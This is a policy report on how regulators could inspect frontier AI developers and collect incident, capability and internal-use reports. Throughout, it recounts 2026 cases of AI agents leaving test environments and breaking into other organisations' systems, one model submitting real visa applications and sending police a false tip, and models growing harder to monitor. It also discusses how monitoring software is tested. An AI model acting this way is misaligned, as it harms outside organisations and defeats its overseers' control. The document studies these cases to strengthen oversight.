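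American insurance regulators are trying to make inspections of AI more uniform. Each state regulates its own insurance market, and the regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. The association has drafted an evaluation tool for examiners, which about a dozen states agreed to try in a 2026 pilot. Examiners can use it to ask an insurer to count its AI systems by business activity, explain how it governs them, and give details of high-risk systems and of the data that its systems use.

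The tool differs from a survey mainly in that state examiners ask the questions. They already have a legal right to an insurer's records, so they can compare its count of AI systems with its software contracts and ask why a pricing model is missing. The insurer normally pays for the examination, but the state chooses the examiner, which avoids the worst feature of the system in Gujarat.

Examiners can fill in the same form and still reach different judgements, as bank examiners did with their common rating scale. The states could easily test for this because many insurers operate in several of them. Two states could examine the same insurer's claims model without conferring, then compare their answers. If only one rated the model high-risk, the association would know which question to rewrite.

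### The EU AI Office and its first requests

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The testers can use a programming interface or request other access, including to source code.

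These powers are broad, but the articles of the AI Act that grant them don't expressly mention entering a developer's offices. The developer may therefore supply the version that testers see. A tester should ask for evidence that customers or staff use the same version, such as a digital fingerprint of the model's weights that the Office can compare with the developer's release records.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. Information from these channels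 can help the Office decide which documents to request, since a request works best when officials already know that a particular test or incident log exists.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the Office documents voluntarily, after AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. The Office judged those documents insufficient, Constantin reports, citing Euronews.

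That judgement doesn't show that either company tried to mislead the Office, because a developer that chooses what to send can be honest and still omit information nobody has asked for. Unlike voluntary files, the formal requests specify the questions and carry a penalty for incomplete or misleading answers.

The Commission later sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which cites the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal probes that month, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic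 replies as probes loom*. By then 15 weeks had passed since the first requests, enough time for a developer to replace the model in question.

The Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If there were eight frontier developers and the unit did nothing else, it could assign five people to each. At present, the strictest duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, for example about computing power and test results.

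The law may also keep inspectors from seeing some of the most important evidence. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the two companies' incidents. If they are right, the Office could inspect a model on sale but not the tests of its successor, even if the successor attacked somebody during those tests. Legislators could close this gap by exempting research only while it has no effects outside the developer.

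Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to compel access, so it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The companies may have had good reasons, but an authority that depends on goodwill can lose access just when a more capable model arrives.

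### How many inspections are enough

The number of visits an authority needs depends on how rare the problem is. If 10 percent of firms hide something, a single random inspection has a 90 percent chance of landing on an honest firm. The chance that 20 inspections all do is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 percent. The authority therefore has about an 88 percent chance of catching at least one firm:

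chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − share of firms hiding something) ^ number of inspections

This assumes that an inspection always finds what a firm is hiding.

| Share of firms hiding something | Chance that 20 inspections catch at least one | The same, if inspectors miss half of what firms hide | Inspections needed for a 95 percent chance, if inspectors miss nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
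| 20 percent | 99 percent | 88 percent | 14 |
| 10 percent | 88 percent | 64 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 64 percent | 40 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 18 percent | 10 percent | 299 |

The figures are for a long list of firms. The chances are somewhat better on a short list, because inspectors don't visit the same firm twice.

Unskilled inspectors are a bigger problem than a small budget. New York City found one problem where the state found at least 17. If 10 percent of firms were hiding a problem and inspectors caught only one in 17 of those problems, 20 visits would have an 11 percent chance of catching any firm. The city would gain far more from training its reviewers than from doubling the number of reviews.

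Finding no violations is also weaker evidence of compliance than it looks. If 20 random inspections find nothing, as many as 14 percent of firms could still be hiding something, because at that rate a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in 20. An authority that reports "no violations found" should also publish this upper limit on the share of firms that could be violating the rules.

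Random inspections can also correct the reports of firms that nobody visits. Suppose 200 firms report 4,000 AI errors in a year. The authority picks 20 firms at random, whose own reports add up to 380 errors, and its inspectors find 570. The inspected firms had 1.5 times as many errors as they reported, so the authority applies that ratio to everyone:

corrected total = all reported errors × errors inspectors found ÷ errors the inspected firms reported = 4,000 × 570 ÷ 380 = 6,000

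The authority visited a tenth of the firms, so it could also have multiplied the 570 by ten to get 5,700. The ratio is usually better because it corrects for a sample whose firms happen to be larger or smaller than average. These 20 firms reported 380 errors, slightly less than a tenth of the total, so they were probably a little smaller than average.

A single firm can distort the ratio of errors found to errors reported. Suppose one of the 20 firms had reported 10 errors and inspectors found 160, while the other 19 had reported 370 and inspectors found 410. The ratio for those 19 alone would give a corrected total of about 4,400 instead of 6,000. The authority should therefore inspect all the largest firms, sample only the rest, and publish a range with its estimate. The corrected total will also be too low if inspectors overlook errors.

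The correction works only if the authority chose the 20 firms at random. If it had visited firms it already suspected, the ratio would be too high for the rest. The authority can use the ratio to correct a national figure but not to fine anyone, because the ratio doesn't show which of the other 180 firms understated their errors.

### Inspecting every frontier developer

These calculations are of little use for choosing which frontier developers to inspect. If one of eight developers hides something and inspectors visit four at random, they will miss it half the time. An authority can inspect every developer each year because there are so few. It should use sampling within each company, where there are too many records to read them all.

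Suppose a developer's monitoring software flags 5,000 sessions in a year in which an AI agent may have broken its rules. The developer reports 12 of them to the authority. Inspectors pick 300 of the other 4,988 at random, read them and decide that the developer should have reported six. That rate of 2 percent suggests that the developer left out about 100 in total. Because the inspectors found only six, the true number could be anywhere from about 40 to 215, but even the low end is more than three times what the developer reported. If the inspectors had found none, they could be fairly confident that the developer had left out fewer than 50.

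The inspectors also need to know what the software fails to flag. Reading random sessions would take too long if only a few among millions contain serious violations. Instead, the inspectors could stage 50 sessions in which an agent breaks a rule and count how many the software flags. If it flags 30, it may be missing about 40 percent of real violations too, though staged ones may be easier or harder to spot. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, so inspecting a whole company would take a team.

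**Advance notice matters less when inspecting an AI developer than a factory, provided the developer has kept logs.** A developer that knows inspectors are coming can't easily change what its agents have already done. It could delete logs or leave some out of the list it gives inspectors, so they should choose the sample themselves and check that the list is complete, for instance by comparing it with the developer's computing bills. Inspectors should still make some visits without notice, because staff can stop using a risky model internally just before an announced visit. When they arrive, they could ask several employees to show them which model they are using.

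Developers will reasonably object that inspectors could leak trade secrets, since a model's weights or training methods may be worth billions of dollars to a rival. But inspectors rarely need to take these off-site. They can read logs and run tests on the developer's own machines, and leave with counts, notes and copies of the few records that show a violation. The developer can then see which files they open, so inspectors should also open files they don't need, so as not to reveal what they suspect. The law could also bar inspectors from working for a competing developer for a year or two. That might make it harder to recruit them, and the authority would have to pay them more.

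Capture is a harder problem because few people can do this work. Many of them have worked for a developer or may want to, and outside evaluators often depend on developers for access to their models. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may get late access to the next model, or none. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* addresses how to judge the skills and independence of outside evaluators, and the AI Office has held a workshop on the same question.

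The remedies from Gujarat would help here. The authority, not the developer, would assign the evaluator and pay it from a levy on all developers, and the law would guarantee the evaluator access even if its last report was harsh. With only eight developers, evaluators and developers will soon get to know each other even if assignments are random, so back-checks matter more. A team from another country's authority could do them by judging 30 of the 300 sessions that the first team read, without seeing the first team's answers. If the first team had called all 30 harmless and the second objected to five, the authority should repeat the inspection before relying on its results.

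## Collecting reports of frontier AI incidents

An authority that inspects every frontier developer once a year still depends on the developers to tell it what goes wrong between visits. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Officials and the public learned about these incidents mostly from company announcements, outside researchers and journalists, and rarely from legally required reports.

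### What each regime asks for

The main difference between the regimes is how bad an event has to be before a developer must report it.

| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", mostly deaths, injuries or catastrophic losses | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable police or safety agency |
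| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities |
| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | The federal government, those affected and the public |
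| Australia's proposal | Perhaps misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | Undecided | Undecided |

The incident section of California's law, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to cover only four things: the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to ask when the developer discovered the incident, although the 15-day deadline runs from that date. The Office of Emergency Services should add that question, because otherwise it can't tell from the form whether a report is late.

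California exempts these reports from its public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. EU officials also have a duty of confidentiality. The White House, by contrast, told Anthropic in October that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the public and the affected organisations.

The maximum penalties differ widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeat violations. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly sales, which would be $1.5 billion for a developer with sales of $50 billion.

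The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, issued its reporting demand on 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted visa applications. The statement, reproduced in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls reporting "not optional" but cites no law, and the White House has not named any penalty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, six days after the demand. The task force gave a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, the job of building a reporting system, and it has until mid-February 2027 to settle the government's approach. Until then, the demand is better described as strong political pressure than as a legal duty to report.

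Australia's plan for mandatory reporting is also tentative. On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government website. The recommendation on reporting is only to "consider" making it mandatory, with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on a site that tracks such incidents. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) nevertheless describes the result as a mandate. The government also plans "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and new AI laws could start in 2027.

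### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the environment in which the company was testing them and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
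- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law sets the scale of such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

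The break-in is not known to have killed or injured anyone, or to have caused losses near $1 billion. That leaves deception, the only one of the four that requires no actual harm. The state would have had to conclude that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely leaving the test environment, and that the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official who wanted a report could have argued both points, but the law's wording makes the opposite conclusion easy to defend. Whether the models had passed the law's compute threshold was a separate question.

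The definition suits machines that can injure people better than it suits software agents, which mostly act on other computers. If an agent broke into a hospital supplier, copied its files and caused $10 million in damage, California's provisions on harm would require a report only if somebody was hurt.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should not have vetoed his broader earlier bill, according to Pho. Legislators also weakened SB 53 itself after the technology industry lobbied them, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, defends mandatory transparency as the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling developers how to build their models, but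 a weak one for defining incidents narrowly, since a developer can report a break-in without changing how it trains or tests.

### Who knew, and who told whom

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | How it came to light | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July | July | OpenAI announced it and notified the EU's AI Office | California: no. EU: disputed |
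| OpenAI agents at RubyGems, a registry of software packages | May | Unknown | Outside researchers published their findings on 11 September, four months later | EU: unclear |
| OpenAI agent at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | About August | OpenAI emailed the government in September, about a month after discovering it | Australia had no AI incident law |
| Gemini's intrusions at three companies | During a test by an outside laboratory | Nearly two months before Google told the public | The *Wall Street Journal* asked Google for comment | No clear duty |
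| Anthropic model's visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October and the White House the next day | No clear duty |

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports the Medicare and Gemini delays and concludes that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

RubyGems is the hardest of these cases to judge. The registry's operators saw an attack on 12 May and suspended new registrations without knowing who was responsible. In September, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reported that outside researchers blamed OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Kovacs's *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (2026). The company later said its agents had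 used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, but it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, gives two possible reasons for OpenAI's silence. Either it had failed to find the incident in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face break-in gave it a reason to search them, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. Public evidence doesn't show which is true, so nobody can fairly call this strategic underreporting. An inspector could investigate by checking whether any employee had opened the relevant logs before September.

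In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the incident but waited until it had finished its internal investigation to report it, and then wrote to a general public inbox. The company has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show the government in Canberra was slow too. A law that sets a deadline for developers should also name an office that answers reports at any hour, because a prompt report does little good if nobody reads it for a week.

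Faster detection would have helped more than shorter reporting deadlines in two cases involving Anthropic. In July, an Anthropic model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. Anthropic detected this about two months later, in late September, and told the police within a week or two, in early October. It took more than four months to detect the visa application submitted in May. If these events had counted as incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline would have saved at most 12 days compared with California's 15-day deadline, and neither would have started to run until Anthropic noticed.

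NHTSA has the same difficulty with Tesla's crash reports. AI developers can look for incidents more easily than carmakers can, because AI agents' actions usually leave logs. The law could require developers to search the logs of every test within, say, 30 days, and to repeat the search whenever another developer announces a new kind of incident.

The Gemini intrusions raise the question of who should report an incident when an outsider runs the test. Google built the model, but another laboratory was testing it and may have noticed the problem first. The state laws require the developer to report. If a law requires only one of the two to report, the other should have to share what it knows with that one within a day or so, because otherwise the developer can truthfully say that it discovered nothing.

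### Whether EU law required the Hugging Face report

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. An AI system's malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four things:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

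Fischer and Presta think this arguably leaves out the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

Which incidents the definition covers depends heavily on what counts as serious harm to property. A company that has to rebuild its servers after an intrusion has clearly lost something. But if an agent copies confidential files and leaves every machine working, a court that read the definition strictly might find no harm to property.

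A voluntary code of practice for the AI Act supports the broader reading. Developers that sign it, as OpenAI has, have five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. A developer that follows the code would therefore report a break-in like this one even if a court read the Act more narrowly, but the code doesn't cover developers that refuse to sign.

The dispute made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. It matters more for the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI also filed no report on a case in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion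 forum. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

The spokesperson's statement shows that there was no report, but not that OpenAI broke the law. The duty to report already applied in May, but Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The case that OpenAI had to report is weak if, as OpenAI says, its agents only collected public information. It is considerably stronger if they tried to steal credentials, though the Act's definition still requires harm, and an unsuccessful attempt may have caused none.

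The EU could end the argument by adding intrusion into another organisation's systems to the definition. This would be better than relying on guidelines, because a developer that must decide quickly whether to report needs a rule its lawyers can't dispute.

### Definitions that would have caught more

Several proposals would make developers report what a model did, even if it caused little or no harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI had once opposed the law, and it was the first major developer to ask for changes.

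Federal agencies published a broader definition in October, in voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Under this definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if the main cause was an outsider tricking the agent.

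Applied to the five cases, the definitions would probably give these results:

| Incident | California's current law | OpenAI's proposal | Federal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | Yes | Yes |
| RubyGems | Not clearly | Only if the agents sought confidential data | Probably |
| Medicare portal | Not clearly | Only if the agent could have reached confidential data | Probably |
| Gemini | Not clearly | Probably | Probably |
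| Visa applications | Not clearly | No | Probably |

OpenAI's proposal would be an improvement, but it is designed for break-ins. Anthropic's model used a form that anyone can fill in, so it had no security to get past. Its action was still serious, because it had been working on a practice copy and submitted the real form when the copy failed to load. If lawmakers want to know when models exceed their instructions, they should use a definition close to the federal one.

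GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, would also require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, counts near misses as incidents but notes that researchers had not agreed on a definition.

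GovAI's most valuable proposal is to include training and internal use. All five cases in the table happened, or may have happened, during testing or other work before a model's release, and a law that covers only models on sale would miss such cases. Near misses are also worth reporting because they can expose weaknesses that outsiders don't see. If an agent tries to leave its test environment ten times and a firewall stops it every time, only the developer learns that its safety depends on one firewall.

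### Records, investigations and repairs

A wider duty to report is of limited use if developers have already deleted the evidence. The outside researchers described the RubyGems incident four months after it happened, and Anthropic found the May visa application after a similar delay. A developer that deleted its agents' logs after 90 days would have lost the records of both incidents. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. A minimum retention period of one year would have covered every case in the table. Storing logs probably costs far less than running the agents did.

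GovAI also wants more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. RubyGems' staff could see the attack in May, and researchers later attributed it to OpenAI partly because many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details. If developers had to label their agents' traffic, a victim could contact the right company the same day. Some agents might drop the label when they misbehave, so the authority should use labels but not rely on them.

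The brief calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI says the limited scope left important questions unanswered. A developer that invites an investigator can decide which records to show and when the investigation ends. For the worst cases, the authority should appoint the investigator and set the scope, for the same reasons it should appoint auditors. It can leave ordinary near misses to the developer, because a few skilled investigators could not look into all of them.

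GovAI's last proposal would require developers to plan repairs, show that they made them, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) blames recent incidents on faulty test environments that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. If that is right, the proposal could be cheap and effective, because once one developer reported a badly isolated test, the others could check their own tests within days. But if the cause lies in what models learn during training, fixing the test environment will only hide the problem until someone deploys the model.

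### Burden, secrecy and too many reports

From January 2027, a developer could have to report a single serious incident to California, New York, Illinois, the EU and the White House. The forms and deadlines differ, and the staff who fill in the forms may also be the ones trying to stop the damage. This burden is a good reason for governments to share one form, but not to require fewer reports.

California's law already has a way to reduce the duplication. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but it breaks California law if it makes that choice and doesn't comply. California could therefore give legal force to standards that are voluntary at the federal level. The October guidance may not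 qualify as it stands. The state would also need to ask for copies of the reports, because the federal standard doesn't have to require developers to send them to California.

Developers also worry about how a candid report will be used. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed and what engineers knew could be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbour, which would protect developers from some legal consequences if they report early.

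The United States has a precedent in cybersecurity, a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Congress has kept the protection in place only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. Protection that might soon lapse gives companies little incentive to share information, since a lawsuit over a report may come two years later.

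The White House task force may be moving toward limiting the regulatory liability of AI companies that report incidents. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog, says that in November the task force advised agencies to do this for the next 12 months. But EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, describes talks about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The difference matters because protecting the victims of an attack is much easier to justify than protecting the company whose agent carried it out.

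Like immunity in aviation, a safe harbour for developers should be narrow. It makes most sense for near misses inside the company and least for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which the victim can report. The safe harbour could stop courts and regulators from using the report itself against the developer, but still let the victim sue using other evidence. The developer should lose this protection if it reports late or leaves out something it knew.

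The need for secrecy also doesn't justify failing to tell victims about an incident. SB 53's incident section requires developers to report to the state, but not to tell the organisation whose systems a model entered. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls for timely notice to the right people in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. After an intrusion, the victim should surely be told first, because it may need to change passwords before an official reads the report. A law can require the developer to tell the victim within 24 hours and still keep the engineering details confidential.

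The strongest objection to wider reporting is that it could overwhelm the authority with reports, as high fines did in the model of banks' reports on money laundering. Suppose eight developers each have 2,000 near misses a year that their own safeguards contained. If an official needs two hours to read each report, the 16,000 reports would take 32,000 hours a year, which is about 20 people working full time, or half the staff of the EU AI Office's safety unit.

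The authority doesn't have to read a full report on every near miss. Each developer could send a monthly count, sorted by type, and a numbered list of cases from which the authority picks five at random for a full report. These reports would also show whether developers were sorting their near misses honestly. The eight developers would submit 480 full reports a year, which one person could read in about 960 hours. Individual reports would still be compulsory whenever an agent affected somebody outside the company or got past the last safeguard.

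### Why few reports can't show that AI is safe

An incident reaches the authority only if it meets the legal threshold, the developer discovers it, and the developer then reports it:

reports = incidents × share above the threshold × share of those discovered × share of those reported

A low number of reported incidents can come from any of the four terms. Suppose one developer has 40 reportable incidents in a year and discovers 36, while another has 200 but monitors its agents badly and discovers 20. If both report every incident they discover, the second developer appears almost twice as safe even though it had five times as many incidents.

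When incidents are rare, the absence of reports is weak evidence that none occurred. If five reportable incidents happen and each has a 20 percent chance of reaching the authority, the chance that none does is about one in three.

In 2026, the AI Office had a formal report on only one of the three OpenAI cases that Euractiv describes: the break-in at Hugging Face. An official who counted only formal reports would have missed the other two. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents through independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements. Reporting laws already existed in several places, so something in them was not working.

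A rise in reports may be good news, since it can result from better monitoring. If a developer doubles its monitoring and its reports go from 20 to 40, the number of incidents may not have changed. To tell whether incidents or detection increased, the authority should ask each developer what share of its agents' sessions it monitors and how many staged violations its software catches. Praising developers for low counts would give them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

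### California's first annual report

California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of required reports, also records this requirement. The summary must contain anonymised totals for the incidents the Office has reviewed, and it may not include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

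The summary can show whether anyone used the reporting system in its first year. The number of confirmed incidents would be a minimum for the true number. Because the form includes a question about internal use, the Office can also say how many incidents involved it. Members of the public can file reports too, and the Office could count theirs separately from developers' reports. A confirmed incident that no developer had reported would be the clearest sign that the duty to report is failing.

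A total of zero would mean much less, because it would be consistent with the Hugging Face break-in and the other four cases. The state has ruled out one of them, and none clearly meets its definition. The total would also exclude models below the compute threshold, near misses, and incidents that developers haven't yet discovered. Because California has no register of the developers it covers, the Office can't be sure how many of them filed nothing.

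Anonymity will also limit outside checks. Estimating the number of unreported incidents from the overlap of two lists requires matching individual entries, which outsiders can't do if they see only a yearly total. The Office can compare its confidential reports with a list of incidents from news stories and researchers, and publish only the result. With so few developers, it may still have to round small numbers so that readers can't guess which company a report came from.

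*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says California will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. The first summary could help if the Office went beyond the legal minimum. The Office could state how many reports it received, how many it judged to be below the threshold, what kinds of event those described, and the typical delay between an incident, its discovery and the report. If many of the reports below the threshold described agents entering other organisations' systems, legislators would have a strong reason to widen the definition before the second summary comes out in January 2028.

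## Collecting reports on capabilities and internal use

A capability report describes what a model could do, whereas an incident report describes something that happened. The only way to find out what a model could do is to give it a task and see whether it succeeds. The result depends on who sets the task and how hard they try to get the model to succeed, so two honest developers can report very different figures for equally capable models.

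### Why honest reports can disagree

Suppose a model breaks into a test computer in 20 percent of its attempts. A developer that allows one attempt per computer will report a success rate of 20 percent. If it instead allows ten attempts and counts a computer as broken into if any attempt succeeds, it will report about 89 percent (1 − 0.8^10), provided the attempts are independent.

Both figures are true. The second is closer to what a government worries about, since a real attacker can usually try again.

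Test results also depend on a model's tools. A model that can only write text may fail a task that it would complete if it could run code and search the web. The model's name may also not identify which version the tester used. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A hacking score for Astra is therefore hard to interpret unless the report includes the tester's level of access.

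| What a comparable report states | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact version, and whether its safeguards were on | A model that refuses dangerous requests may still be able to carry them out |
| The name and version of each test, and any tasks left out | Dropping a few hard tasks raises the score |
| Attempts, time and computing cost per task | More effort usually produces more successes |
| Tools, internet access and permissions | The same model can do more with better tools |
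| Who wrote the instructions, and whether the model trained on similar tasks | Poor instructions can hide an ability, and practice can exaggerate one |
| How well skilled people did, and how long they had | A score of 60 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison |
| Every run, including the ones the developer discarded | Otherwise the developer can choose the run it likes |

Most tests of AI research ability either have no human score to compare with AI or have one from people who worked for 8 or 40 hours. Those scores are a poor guide to how AI compares with humans on problems that take researchers months.

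### What developers must disclose now

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to have a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside evaluators and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The developer sets its own danger thresholds but must follow its framework.

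All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can be little more than a product description, with the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require the number of attempts, the tools or the discarded runs, so a report can comply and leave out most of the information in the table above.

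SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it, so a model used only by the developer's own staff needs no transparency report. Large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer chooses another "reasonable schedule". An earlier draft of the bill would have made the risk assessments public.

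In Europe, developers that sign the AI Act's code of practice write a model report for each model that poses systemic risk. The report describes the model, its risks and why the developer considers them acceptable.

| Document | How often | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California safety framework | Reviewed yearly | Anyone | No official has to, but the attorney general can take violators to court |
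| California transparency report | At each release | Anyone | The same |
| California internal-use summary | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | A few state officials | The same |
| EU model report | By the time the model goes on the market, then normally every six months for the developer's most capable models | The AI Office | The AI Office, which can also test the model |

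The internal-use summary is the weakest part of California's law. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it requires only a confidential submission channel for the summaries and strict limits on who may read them. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general enforces this ban, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026), but would first need a reason to suspect that a summary was wrong.

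One provision requires developers that redact a published document to explain the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years, which could help an investigator. Legislators could extend this rule by requiring developers to keep the complete assessment behind each confidential summary.

### Stronger models inside the companies

Public reports become less useful as developers keep more of their best models to themselves. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale. Many employees doubted that the companies could release these models safely. Some people at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

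The sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" is not a measurement, but there is public evidence that the gap is real. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself. If the companies keep their best models internal, California's transparency reports will describe only the weaker ones.

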